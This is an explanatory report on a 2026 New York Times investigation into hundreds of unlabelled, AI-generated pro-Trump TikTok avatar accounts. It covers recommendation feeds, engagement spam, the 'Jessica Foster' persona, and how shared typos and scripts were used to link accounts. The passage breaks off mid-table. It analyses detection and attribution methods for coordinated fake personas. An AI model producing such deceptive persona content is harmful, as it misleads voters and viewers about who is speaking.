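# The New York Times investigation of 304 AI-generated pro-Trump TikTok accounts (2026)

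## The New York Times report of April 2026 and the terms it uses

In April 2026 The New York Times reported that it had found hundreds of TikTok accounts posting videos of AI-generated people who praised President Donald Trump. *Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media* (Hsu, 2026) begins with three of the videos, in which all the women are AI-generated. In one, a blonde films herself with a group of women at a racetrack. The others show a brunette with a group at a stadium and a redhead with a group at a basketball court. All three speak the same line, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend," and all three videos carry the same caption, with the same missing space: "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!"

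The newspaper counted at least 304 TikTok accounts sharing material of this kind, and outside researchers found about twenty more accounts on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. The speakers were mostly good-looking men and women who talked to the camera about the "radical left", the war in Iran, abortion or the singer Bad Bunny. Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Nothing on the accounts that the Times reviewed identified them as AI-generated. Trump had reposted content from at least one account, whose platinum-blonde avatar made unfounded claims about California's governor. Neither the Times nor the researchers found a similar left-leaning network. Shared wording, pictures and sounds linked many of the accounts, but Hsu could not establish who ran them. TikTok attributed them to spammers.

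The New York Times published the article online on 17 April 2026 and in print the next day, on page 6 of Section B of the New York edition. Hsu covers the flow of information online for the paper, including foreign influence, political speech and disinformation. Other newspapers ran shorter versions, and the cuts made the story somewhat more purely political. In the original, Hsu wrote that some of the accounts seemed less concerned with politics than with collecting followers and comments, that several looked like romance scams, and that others sold hair-removal cream or tours to China. Many of the rest, Hsu added, "seemed intent on manipulating the audience's political opinion." The version in Malaysia's The Star, *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, omits that whole paragraph. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's version omits it too, along with TikTok's statement about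 spammers.

The article came out 200 days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, held in the middle of Trump's four-year term. As USAFacts explains in *Midterm election definition*, voters in midterms choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and so decide which party holds the majority in each chamber. Trump was not on the ballot, so the videos could help his party only indirectly, by making viewers warmer towards Republican candidates or more likely to vote. Democrats won both chambers, according to the projections in CBS News' *2026 midterm election results* (2026). Elections have too many causes for this result to show whether the videos influenced anyone.

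Hsu consulted several outside researchers. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University found a dozen more accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Purdue's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands* lists a database of political deepfake incidents among the lab's projects. Eric Nelson, an analyst at Alethea, a New York company that has sold protection against hostile online narratives since 2019, found nine accounts on YouTube. He told Hsu that this was the first time he had seen something like it. Alethea has a commercial interest in the subject, and it ends its own notice about the investigation by telling organisations how much they need this sort of insight, but that is no reason to doubt that the nine accounts existed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that has used live software demonstrations since 2023 to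 teach the public what AI can do, thought the accounts were meant to create a false impression of majority opinion. Hsu did not credit CivAI with finding any accounts.

### What began in January 2026

The Times began tracking the accounts in January 2026, but it did not establish that they were created then. Second-hand summaries can blur this distinction. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, for example, says the paper tracked down "at least 304 such accounts on TikTok alone since January", which a reader could take to mean that all 304 were created since January. The verb "emerge" in the Times's own headline could be misread the same way.

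Hsu wrote that it is difficult to tell exactly when or where the accounts originated. On nearly all of them, the first visible video was less than a year old, which means it was posted after about April 2025. The accounts themselves may be older, because an owner can delete old videos or leave an account idle for months before posting anything. A few individual dates are firmer. The avatar that Trump reposted appeared in her first two posts on 15 January 2026. The Times found another account in early February, just after it had started posting as a brown-eyed brunette, though the account may have existed before then.

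The claim that more than 300 fake accounts were created in the first months of 2026 goes beyond the evidence. Some or even most of them may have been, but Hsu's figures don't distinguish new accounts from older ones that the newspaper had only just noticed. The figures also don't show how fast the number of accounts grew, because a tally kept over several months of searching will rise even if nobody opens a new account.

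The figure of 304 is also a minimum, and it includes some accounts that had disappeared by the time the article came out. It is a count of accounts, not of operators, of whom there could be one or hundreds, or of invented people, since the same characters appeared on more than one account.

### How an unknown account reaches viewers

A TikTok account with no followers can still get a video in front of strangers, which is essential to understanding the case. The app has two main feeds. Pew Research Center (2024) defines the Following page as a feed made up solely of posts from accounts that the user follows. The For You page, which is the app's home screen, shows videos picked by software, and the user need not follow the people who made them.

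In a post on its recommendations, TikTok (2023) outlined how its system ranks videos by how likely each user is to be interested in them. The system uses what the user has liked, shared, commented on and followed, along with details of the video such as its caption, sound and hashtags. It gives less weight to settings such as language and country. Watching a longer video to the end counts as a strong sign of interest. An account's follower count and record of earlier hits are not direct factors, although having many followers tends to bring an account more views. TikTok also mixes in some videos that have few likes or no obvious link to the user's interests, partly to help people find new creators.

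The system can place a video of an AI avatar in some strangers' feeds even if the account that posted it is only a day old. If those strangers watch it through or leave a comment, that is evidence that people with similar tastes may like it too, and the system can recommend it to them. An operator with many accounts can try this repeatedly and needs only a few of the videos to become popular.

Researchers outside TikTok have also found that watching strongly influences the feed. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts through the mobile app. The accounts first searched for one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. TikTok's feed adjusted both to what the accounts watched and to explicit signals such as marking a video "Not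 Interested". When accounts that had been rejecting a topic started watching it again, many of their feeds filled with it again. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) ranks watching as the strongest influence on the feed, ahead of following an account, whereas an earlier audit had ranked following first. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues did not cover politics, but if watching has the same effect there, someone who watches a pro-Trump avatar out of disbelief may well be shown more videos like it.

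Two things complicate this picture for the spring of 2026. TikTok wrote that it does not recommend duplicated content or anything it considers spam, so in principle the three opening videos should have had trouble getting recommended. Each showed a different woman in a different place, so they may not have counted as duplicates, but Hsu did not report how TikTok's systems handled them. In January 2026, a new, majority-American-owned company also took over responsibility for the US recommendation algorithm and US content moderation. The announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, included a plan to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. TikTok's 2023 explanation and the 2025 audit both predate this change, so the feed Americans saw in April 2026 may have worked somewhat differently from what they describe.

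The potential audience is large. In August 2026, 37% of US adults used TikTok and 20% regularly got news there, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026). Among adults under 30, 39% did. The audience is not an obvious match for a pro-Trump message, since 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican regularly got news on TikTok, compared with 22% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

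### Spam, persuasion and the words for them

An AI avatar is a realistic but non-existent person, generated by AI, who appears to speak or pose in videos or pictures, such as the blonde at the racetrack. A persona is the identity that an account claims for its avatar, such as a soldier, or a nurse or farmer from a named US state. An operator can change the avatar and keep the persona, or use the same avatar on several accounts with different personas. A template is a script, caption or scene that recurs with small changes across videos or accounts, such as the line about having just made a friend.

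Engagement is the views, likes, comments, shares and follows that posts and accounts receive. Platforms use these counts to rank posts. Engagement spam is mass posting on any subject to attract engagement, usually for money. A covert influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it.

TikTok, which applied its own rules to the 304 accounts, has a more detailed working definition of a covert influence operation. According to Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, the company's investigators look for evidence that accounts are coordinating with each other, for instance because one entity operates them all or because they share devices. They also look for evidence that the accounts mislead users or TikTok's systems, perhaps by hiding their location or posing as people they are not, and that they are trying to manipulate public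 debate to affect what a community believes or decides. Pegum, then TikTok's global head of product for authenticity and transparency, also noted that people who are only after money often use elections to drive engagement. TikTok bans that too, but calls it a covert influence operation only if it meets the same criteria.

One account can be both spam and political persuasion. In a hypothetical example, an account called "Katie from Iowa" shows an AI avatar in a barn who tells viewers every evening that real Americans will keep Congress Republican in November, and asks them to comment with the name of their state. The man who runs the account lives abroad and has no opinion about Congress. He tried recipes first, then puppies, and found that Trump brought in the most comments. Once the account has 20,000 followers, he plans to use it to sell face cream. His motive and method make this engagement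 spam. But a viewer who thinks Katie is a neighbour is also being asked to vote Republican, and whatever effect that has on the viewer doesn't depend on why the man posted it.

If he ran forty accounts like Katie's, they would be coordinated and would mislead people. The only remaining question would be whether he was trying to manipulate public debate or just using it to get comments. The answer would change if a political consultant paid him to post the same videos, even though viewers would see no difference.

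For this reason, the videos alone are not enough to determine what kind of operation produced them. That requires attribution, which means establishing which person, company or state runs an account or network. Attribution usually depends on evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as payments, devices and login records. The Times worked from the public side of the accounts, while TikTok could see more of the technical side. TikTok's finding of "zero indication of covert influence operations" is a judgement about all 304 accounts under the company's own criteria. Even if that finding is correct, it does not establish how many viewers believed what a persona such as Katie told them.

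## AI-run accounts and fake pro-Trump women before the report, 2025 to March 2026

Mass-produced AI video and AI-generated Trump supporters both existed before the Times began tracking accounts in January 2026. In 2025, people were running TikTok accounts that posted large numbers of AI clips on subjects ranging from toddlers to explosions. By the end of that year, someone was also building a large Instagram following for a fictional soldier who often appeared in pictures with Trump. The 304 accounts combined these two ideas, but the same people were not necessarily involved.

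### Mass-produced AI video on TikTok

Video generators improved a great deal in 2025. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in October that new models from Google and OpenAI could turn written instructions into detailed video with voices for the characters (TBIJ, 2025). Anyone could now make a talking avatar without an actor or a camera. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes TikTok accounts on which an invented person recited what a real creator had said in a popular video. NPR could not find out who ran the accounts or why.

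The most detailed figures on accounts built from AI content come from *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 December 2025 by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms and their algorithms. *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* examines "agentic AI accounts", a term from AI Forensics' earlier study of 153 such accounts, *AI Generated Algorithmic Virality*. The owners of these accounts use generative AI to automate making posts, so that they can try many and see which ones the platform's ranking system picks up. "Agentic" is a little misleading because it suggests software that acts on its own, whereas people own these accounts. The researchers inferred much of the automation from how often and how repetitively the accounts posted.

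To find the accounts, the researchers trained a TikTok feed to show them AI content. They opened a new account and watched a few dozen AI-generated posts. Then they scrolled through the For You page, watching whatever looked AI-generated to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They did this for two hours at a time on 1 July, 17 July and 4 August 2025, exported the watch history, and removed accounts that did not post AI content. They examined 383 accounts in all. From 13 August to 13 September they monitored 354 of them, using a browser that visited each profile daily and recorded its videos and views.

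Those 354 accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views in total. The post count covers everything visible on the accounts, although the study's summary reads as if they had uploaded it all during the month of monitoring. Only 9,898 of the posts were made that month, by 205 of the accounts. These active accounts averaged about one post a day, but 61 posted more than once a day, 11 made more than a hundred posts in the month, and the busiest, which imitated news footage, made 374. One account posted 70 times in a single day.

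Posting more did not reliably bring more views. The correlation between uploads and views was only 0.20 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), and none of the ten busiest accounts was among the ten most viewed. Uploads correlated more strongly with new followers (0.57). Stanusch and colleagues attribute the weak link with views to the few viral videos that outweigh everything else an account has posted. Each video therefore has a small chance of drawing a large audience, and AI makes videos cheap to produce. The researchers estimated that 10,289 of the videos cost between $8,100 and $25,800 in total to produce, or roughly 80 cents to $2.50 each.

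About two thirds of the accounts repeated one format with slight variations. Some posed as human influencers, showing the same AI character in post after post and writing captions in the first person. A few were political. One of these, nocturnal_ai, mixed anti-immigrant videos with posts for and against candidates in Poland's 2025 elections. Its 109 videos had about 8.4 million views by mid-September. The account became inaccessible on 17 October, probably because TikTok had deleted it.

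#### Labels

The researchers checked 25,150 of the posts for AI labels and found none on 55%. Creators had applied TikTok's official label to 30% and mentioned AI only in the caption or hashtags of another 12%. TikTok itself had applied a generic label to 1.38%. This figure somewhat understates the company's efforts, since it had less reason to label posts that creators had already labelled, but TikTok's label appeared on only 2.4% of the posts whose creators had disclosed nothing. On a further 293 posts, a hidden marker suggested that TikTok's system had wrongly classified the video as not AI-generated.

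Labelled videos reached about as many people as unlabelled ones, but much of the sample consisted of things like talking animals, which viewers don't need to believe are real. Operators presumably have more to lose by labelling an avatar who claims to be a nurse from Ohio. Viewers seemed more suspicious of serious subjects. Among posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one in the first 50 that mentioned AI or asked whether the video was real, and the rate was highest for political accounts and imitation news. The search used a list of English keywords, so it would have missed doubts in other languages. Viewers who didn't express doubt also didn't necessarily believe the videos, since 30% of all comments consisted only of an emoji.

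#### Income

TikTok pays creators directly through its Creator Rewards Program, but few of these videos could earn anything from it. An account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and each video must be at least a minute long and have at least 1,000 views. In the sample, 129 accounts had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and 62 of the 89 had made at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13% of posts qualified, though the summary gives this as a share of the posts by the 129 accounts and the main text as a share of all the videos. The main obstacle was length, because the video generators of the time produced clips of five to eight seconds. One creator worked around this by joining two versions of the same story, in which a cat rescues children buried under cement.

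So most operators who wanted money had to find other sources of income. Twelve accounts carried advertisements or sponsored posts, and 38 used their profiles to promote AI tools or courses on making viral videos. Two built up an audience and then started selling health supplements, and their engagement fell steeply. Two accounts are a small sample, but they suggest that followers gained with one subject may not stay for another, so a persona like "Katie from Iowa" might struggle to sell unrelated products such as face cream.

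Some of the tools also provided ideas for videos. Stanusch and colleagues examined Yapper.so, a website that offers a catalogue of "viral" video formats with the prompts already written. Its front page used fake clips of Trump as examples. One TikTok account in the sample had posted videos that closely resembled the site's own. Two strangers who start from the same prompt can easily make near-identical videos, so a resemblance between accounts is weak evidence that one person runs them.

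#### Limits of the study

All these figures describe what TikTok recommended to one very unusual user. The researchers had trained the feed to show AI content, and watching each trend led TikTok to recommend more like it, including many sexualised women. They worked from Italy, which partly explains why 22% of the accounts were set to Italian. They identified AI imagery by eye, following a guide, and then treated every post from an AI-only account as AI-generated.

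The sample therefore can't show how much of TikTok is AI-generated, what share of all its AI videos lack a label, or how fast such accounts were multiplying. Of the 354 accounts, 65% dated from 2025, but a feed that favours whatever is popular that week will turn up many new accounts, and older ones may already have disappeared. By 13 November 2025, 68 of the original 383 were inaccessible. The study is much better evidence of how the business worked. Accounts posted cheaply made clips with many variations on one idea, and for most of them income was uncertain at best.

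### "Jessica Foster", the soldier on Instagram

Jessica Foster was an AI-generated blonde in US Army uniform. Her Instagram account carried no AI label and gained more than a million followers in about four months. The 304 accounts were all on TikTok, so hers was not among them, and her operator used one character instead of many. Her pictures showed her next to an F-22 fighter jet, with Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky, and on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran. The Daily Beast counted at least six "meetings" with Trump between New Year and 12 March 2026.

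Sources disagree about when she first appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, dates her first video to Thanksgiving (27 November 2025). Diaz (2026), in the Fast Company article *Post-truth and beyond*, says the profile went live on 14 December. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026) notes both dates and uses the earlier one. November looks more likely, because the Post and The Daily Beast both quoted the first post, and The Daily Beast also dates the account's start to that month. The first post's caption asked straight men who liked an "American army girl" to leave a comment.

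The pictures were full of mistakes. She wore a staff sergeant's insignia in some and a one-star general's in others. Her name tape read "JESSICA", where the Army puts the surname, and she gave a speech to the "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. A picture from the Super Bowl had the Kansas City Chiefs in the background, although they had missed the playoffs. Veterans and members of the conservative forum Free Republic spotted some of the errors, according to Diaz. Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* reports that users of a military forum on Reddit also noticed an Air Force logo where her rank should have been. The Army told the Post that it had no record of her.

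The account kept growing despite this. Its posts drew more than 100,000 comments. Some people pointed out that she was AI, but many others complimented her or sent heart-eyed emojis, and one man asked why she never replied. Diaz concluded that the account's followers didn't really care whether she was real. That may be true of some of them, but the man who asked about replies seems to have cared a lot, and comments are a poor guide to what a million people believed.

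Her Instagram profile linked to a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography, where the operator sold pictures of feet. Diaz reported that tips could exceed $100 on one post. The Daily Beast, citing the same article, put the figure at hundreds of dollars per post. The link later led to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows AI-generated models and labels them. Followers may therefore have first been told that she was AI-generated on the page that asked them for money.

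Reports also differ on what happened at OnlyFans. On 13 March, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing*, the newsletter of the publication Indicator, that the company had told them the account belonged to a creator whose identity it had verified. The pictures there appeared to show a real woman who kept her face hidden. If so, the AI-generated face on Instagram was used to advertise a real person's body. In the Post's report the following week, a spokesperson said that OnlyFans had removed the account for breaking its rules, which require every creator to be a verified adult human. NDTV, summarising the Post, wrote that the creator had not been verified. Both of the company's statements could be true if it had checked the owner's identity and later decided that the persona broke the rules anyway, but OnlyFans did not explain enough to settle this.

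On 18 March, after the Post asked for comment, the account put up a new picture of Foster on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz. Instagram removed it the next day, according to La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026). Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed* reported that Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed the account violated its policies. Copies of the account with the same pictures soon appeared, and the operator remained unidentified.

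### What AI changed

In 2024 Strick (*Unmasking the fake MAGA accounts*) and Polglase, Munsi and colleagues (*‘My identity is stolen’*) described 56 profiles on X that posed as young pro-Trump American women. They traced the photographs on some of the profiles to 17 real European women by searching for the original images. An AI-generated face usually has no original to find and no real person to complain about its use, and the account's operator can show it in a Trump cap or beside the president without doctoring a stolen photograph.

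Generators had also become better at keeping a character's face the same across pictures. Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that researches deepfakes, told the Post that this made it easier to build a persona over many posts and to place the character among real public figures at real events. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, thought that such accounts had multiplied because they were easy to create and adapt and offered an obvious way to make money. She said the political content helped get the pictures into people's feeds. She worried more that somebody could use a collection of these accounts for propaganda. In March 2026 that was a prediction, and Foster's account, which linked to paid pictures, was not an example of it.

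The Post found AI-generated soldiers, truckers and police officers who supported Trump on TikTok, Instagram and X. Another such persona, "Emily Hart", came to light in April. Silverman and Mantzarlis counted ten Instagram accounts, including Foster's, that used fake pictures with celebrities to send followers to paid content. The ten accounts had nearly 3 million followers in total. AI personas could also succeed without politics. Indicator had earlier described an AI-generated woman whose most successful pictures, a set with the wrestler John Cena, got over 3.2 million likes.

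One operator could also run accounts for several AI-generated women at once. In a separate investigation, Indicator found 23 Instagram accounts of AI-generated women wearing clothes with a gambling company's logo. Nineteen of the accounts clearly used the same prompt templates and shared an improbable number of followers, which suggested that one person might be behind them. The shared followers are stronger evidence than the templates, because different people can use the same prompt.

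## How the 304 accounts were found and linked, January to April 2026

Hsu judged that the accounts posted AI-generated videos, that they misled viewers, and that many of them were connected. Evidence for one of these judgements is not necessarily evidence for the others. Somebody who posts labelled AI cartoons of Trump, for example, misleads nobody. Real people can also recite a common script. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described a business that used paid actors and AI-written material for nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The network in *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) combined real influencers' faces with AI voices and redrawn lips, so the people in its videos existed but had never said the words.

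### Signs of AI in the videos

The videos had no AI labels, so the Times had to judge from the footage whether they were AI-generated. Hsu wrote that some showed warped American flags. Flags are difficult for video generators because the stars and stripes have to keep their number and position while the cloth moves.

The speech also had faults. During one week in the spring, ten accounts posted videos of women in military fatigues who all said, with the same unnatural cadence, "If this offends — you good — keep scrolling." An English speaker would pause after "you" rather than before it.

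The avatar on one account was a brunette with brown eyes when the Times began following the account in early February. Over the next 37 videos her appearance changed six times, with her hair turning blonde and her eyes blue. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a co-director of GRAIL, thought that some accounts might be making small changes like these on purpose to reach particular audiences. The changes made it very unlikely that one woman was filming herself, although on their own they would also fit an account that hired several actresses.

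Each of these faults can have an innocent explanation. A beauty filter can bend the background, and a nervous speaker can pause in the wrong place. Several faults together are stronger evidence of AI, but Hsu did not report how many of the 304 accounts showed them, or whether the Times used detection software or had a second person check its judgements. The newspaper probably missed some accounts with more convincing avatars because it looked for visible faults.

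### Signs that the accounts misled viewers

Most of the accounts claimed to come from various American states. An AI avatar doesn't come from any state, but without an AI label, viewers have no reason to doubt the claim. Such an account is therefore deceptive, regardless of who runs it or why.

The Star's version of the article also quotes the accounts' odd English, such as calling Trump their favourite "presidont" and describing themselves as "sharing you the truth". This is weaker evidence, since plenty of real Americans make spelling mistakes or speak English as a second language. The avatar that Trump reposted is a clearer case. It had a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts, on 15 January, and an American one the next day, probably because the operator had picked a different voice.

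### Signs that the accounts were connected

Many of the accounts were "clearly linked", Hsu wrote. They fell into several clusters, each with matching wording, pictures, profile photos and sound effects. Some characters appeared on more than one account: a blonde in braids on a farm at golden hour, a wheelchair user in a purple top, and a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. Several accounts followed one another, and at least 13 had the same biography text.

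Different characters also spoke the same words. Rickey Smiley Morning Show's *A.I.-Generated Fake Influencers Are Pushing Pro-Trump Messaging* describes a woman in military uniform, a man in a work uniform and an older woman who all use the same sentence to bet that they can get a Trump supporter from every state to comment.

Some of these links are stronger than others, because TikTok users often imitate each other. In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of link on 24,463 videos from the two weeks before Germany's 2024 European Parliament election. They connected accounts that had done the same thing, such as using the same sound or writing the same description. About half of the users had used the same sound as someone else at least once, which is unsurprising because TikTok suggests sounds to people posting videos.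 One large cluster formed around "L'amour Toujours", a dance song popular with the German far right. The accounts in this cluster seem to have belonged to ordinary supporters who liked the song.

Identical descriptions produced much more distinct clusters. In one, most usernames consisted of a woman's first name followed by numbers. Most accounts in these clusters had posted only around the election, and in some clusters the same person appeared on several accounts. If the same is true of American TikTok, the shared captions and biographies that Hsu reported are considerably stronger evidence that the accounts are linked than the shared sound effects are.

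Spoken words are harder to assess. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) studied some 793,000 videos about the 2024 US presidential election, posted that August and September. They transcribed the speech and looked for accounts whose videos contained similar words. This linked far too many accounts, because users constantly reuse the same clips of rallies and news programmes. The avatars were not replaying rally speeches, so a line shared between them is somewhat stronger evidence of a link. But TikTok users also mime to each other's recordings, and an operator can make an avatar do the same.

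The order of hashtags worked much better, leading Luceri and colleagues to a group of 68 accounts whose usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name. One sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 of their video descriptions. The accounts also posted within five minutes of one another, and their videos had the same watermark in the top-left corner. More than a third of the videos used synthetic voices, which the researchers sorted into nine types by how the sound was spread across frequencies. Any one of these similarities might have an ordinary cause, but it is hard to think of one that would explain them all.

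Hsu's article also describes several kinds of similarity, but it doesn't specify which accounts shared more than one. Accounts that followed each other may have had no other connection. Some asked viewers to "follow me first", which could be an offer to follow back, and such offers attract other people who want followers.

### Why a shared typing error matters

The three opening videos share the caption "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", which is missing a space after the second comma. The missing space is much better evidence of a common source than the wording, because many Trump supporters might write the same words, but few would leave out the same space.

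The difference can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 pairs of pro-Trump accounts, 100 pairs get their captions from a common source and the other 99,900 are unrelated.

Suppose that half of the common-source pairs, or 50, share the slogan. Because the slogan is an obvious one, suppose that 5% of the unrelated pairs, or 4,995, share it too. Of the 5,045 pairs that share the slogan, only 50, or about 1%, then have a common source.

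The missing space narrows the matches. Accounts that paste their captions from a common source will reproduce the mistake, so all 50 of those pairs still match. Unrelated writers would have to make the same mistake independently. If this happens in one in a hundred of the unrelated pairs that share the slogan, about 50 of them remain, and the chance that a matching pair has a common source rises from 1% to 50%.

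A further match can settle whether a pair has a common source. Suppose 80% of the remaining common-source pairs also share a spoken line, such as "If you support Trump, you just made a friend", but only 2% of the remaining unrelated pairs do.

| What both accounts share | Pairs with a common source | Unrelated pairs | Chance of a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan | 50 | 4,995 | about 1% |
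| The slogan and the missing space | 50 | about 50 | about 50% |
| The slogan, the missing space and the spoken line | 40 | about 1 | about 98% |

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, especially about how rare shared sources are to begin with and how often people make that particular mistake. Leaving out a space after a comma is fairly common, but the caption has a space after "God," and none after "America,", so two unrelated writers would both have to leave out only the second space.

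The biographies are even stronger evidence. At least 13 of them read "Republican&Proud Of you support Trump let me know", followed by the same row of flags and hearts. They all lack spaces around the ampersand and punctuation between the phrases, and "Of" is probably a typo for "If", since O and I are next to each other on the keyboard. It is practically impossible that 13 people wrote this independently.

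The misplaced pause in "If this offends — you good" is the spoken equivalent of the missing space. It is good evidence that the ten accounts used the same script or recording, but weaker evidence that one person ran them, because strangers who put the same sentence into the same speech software may well get the same pause.

### One operator, many customers or imitators

A common source can simply be one operator with many accounts. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes a commercial campaign run from Sri Lanka that used more than 100 of its own Facebook pages and groups to post anti-migrant material about the United Kingdom, apparently just to make money.

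The source can also be a supplier or a teacher. IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* reports that the man behind the Sri Lankan pages also taught students online, and steered them towards British audiences because immigration got strong reactions. Students who follow the same lesson, or customers who buy the same scripts, can end up with very similar accounts without knowing each other or working for the teacher or supplier. The experts Hsu consulted said contractors and marketing companies were already selling AI avatars in bulk, and websites such as Yapper.so offered ready-made prompts.

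The source may also just be a successful video. Someone who sees that it has thousands of comments could paste its caption, including the missing space, into a new post and have an AI avatar speak its line. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) allows for such copying when it describes the spread of AI fakes over several platforms as "coordinated or at minimum copycat".

The details Hsu reported help a little in choosing between these explanations, because they show that the three opening videos were not simple reposts. Wohlert and colleagues explain that a user who downloads a video and uploads it again keeps the pictures and sound but may well change the description. In the opening videos, the description stayed the same and the pictures changed, so somebody had made a new video for an existing script. An operator, a customer or an imitator could have done that.

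Imitation is a less natural explanation for the 13 biographies, because someone repeating a popular video has no particular reason to copy the account's garbled biography too. It seems more likely that one operator was responsible, or that people followed instructions for filling in each profile field.

Posting times could have helped too. Accounts that post within minutes of each other for weeks probably have one operator, because an imitator needs time to notice a video and remake it. Hsu reported only that the ten accounts with women in fatigues posted their versions in the same week, which fits all three explanations. A longer gap wouldn't have ruled out a single operator, since Wohlert and colleagues found that clusters of similar accounts often spread their posts over a longer period. The explanation may also differ between clusters.

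### What the counts mean

The Times's 304 accounts, GRAIL's dozen across three platforms and Nelson's nine on YouTube add up to about 325, which is a minimum. Such accounts were not necessarily rare on the other platforms, despite the small counts, because the Times had been tracking TikTok posts since January and Hsu did not say how long GRAIL and Nelson had searched.

Hsu described many of the 304 accounts, but not all, as linked, and wrote of several clusters rather than one network, although Alethea's notice about the investigation refers to "the network already surfaced by the Times". She did not report the number or size of the clusters, or how many accounts belonged to none. The only links with reported numbers are the 13 biographies and the ten accounts with women in fatigues, which together cover at most 23 accounts, less than 8% of the total. The real share of linked accounts was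 presumably much higher, but readers can't work it out.

It is also unclear what an account had to do to be counted. The article describes the 304 as accounts "sharing the content", meaning AI-generated posts that promoted Trump. An account with one persona and a hundred videos would qualify, but so might a real supporter's account that had uploaded a couple of avatar clips made by someone else.

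A list of the accounts would settle questions like this, but neither the Times nor GRAIL appears to have published one. They also don't appear to have published the search terms or any estimate of how often the reviewers were wrong. GRAIL's researchers do have a database that could hold such material. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) introduced it as a database of political deepfakes, with the content itself and the researchers' descriptions of it. However, it is a collection of incidents, and there is no sign of a separate list of the dozen accounts. The Decoder named one of the TikTok accounts, @perezfernandaus, so readers can examine an example but can't check a total.

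Without a list of the accounts, nobody outside the investigation can check whether any of the 304 belonged to real people or repeat the clustering. Some had already disappeared by April, and TikTok was removing the rest, so even a reader who knew the names might find nothing to look at. If 5% of the accounts had belonged to real people, about 289 would remain and the overall picture would not change, but the error would matter a good deal to the about 15 people whose accounts TikTok was about to remove.

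Without the search terms, readers can't tell whether the Times found accounts by searching for phrases it had already seen. If it did, those accounts would naturally share the phrases. TikTok's recommendations could have the same effect, because the app shows users more of what they watch. In either case, the links between the accounts would be real, but the collection would contain more linked accounts than a random sample of pro-Trump avatars.

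### The absence of a left-leaning equivalent

"Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found any similar left-leaning networks," Hsu wrote. The Times had set out to track posts that promoted Trump, so this is not a reliable measure of the difference between the two sides. Someone who searches for pro-Trump phrases and watches pro-Trump avatars will mostly come across more of them, however many avatars praise Democrats elsewhere on the app.

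A fair comparison would need two new TikTok accounts, one starting from pro-Trump phrases and the other from equivalent phrases about Democrats. Researchers would spend the same number of hours on each and apply the same criteria. They could also start from a pool of videos covering the whole election, as Luceri and colleagues did. That study found coordinated accounts promoting two candidates, identified only as CandidateX and CandidateY, so readers can't tell which parties stood to benefit. It also found a group that sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise. But this was in 2024, and the study looked for coordination of any kind, not for AI avatars.

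The outside researchers hadn't found a left-leaning network either, which is some evidence that no large one existed. They study political deepfakes and online manipulation for a living, so they would have had a reasonable chance of noticing a network of 300 accounts, but they could easily have missed one with 20. Hsu didn't say whether they had searched for a left-leaning network or had just never come across one.

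There may well have been a real difference. The Indian student who created "Emily Hart", the pro-Trump nurse on Instagram, told WIRED that a liberal version of her had flopped. ThePrint reports that he thought Democrats recognised AI slop and engaged with it less, while Trump's supporters were "super dumb". This is one man's experience with one character, and his explanation rests mostly on insulting Trump's supporters. But operators who want engagement will keep whatever gets it, so if others had the same experience, pro-Trump avatars would soon outnumber the rest. Audience size wouldn't explain such a difference, since Pew's survey found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to get news on TikTok.

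Some AI videos were made for people who disliked Trump. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* describes two YouTube channels on which an AI-generated Jack Smith, the former special counsel, sat at a desk and warned of legal trouble ahead for Trump and his allies. The videos got more than a million views. A search for invented left-leaning supporters would have missed them because they impersonated a famous man.

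## Shared scripts, changing faces and requests for comments

The maker of an avatar video can separately change the face, voice, clothes, setting, spoken line, caption and request to viewers. In the three best-documented templates, different speakers used the same words.

| Spoken line | Speakers and settings | What else stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" | A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court, each with a group of women | The caption, including its missing space |
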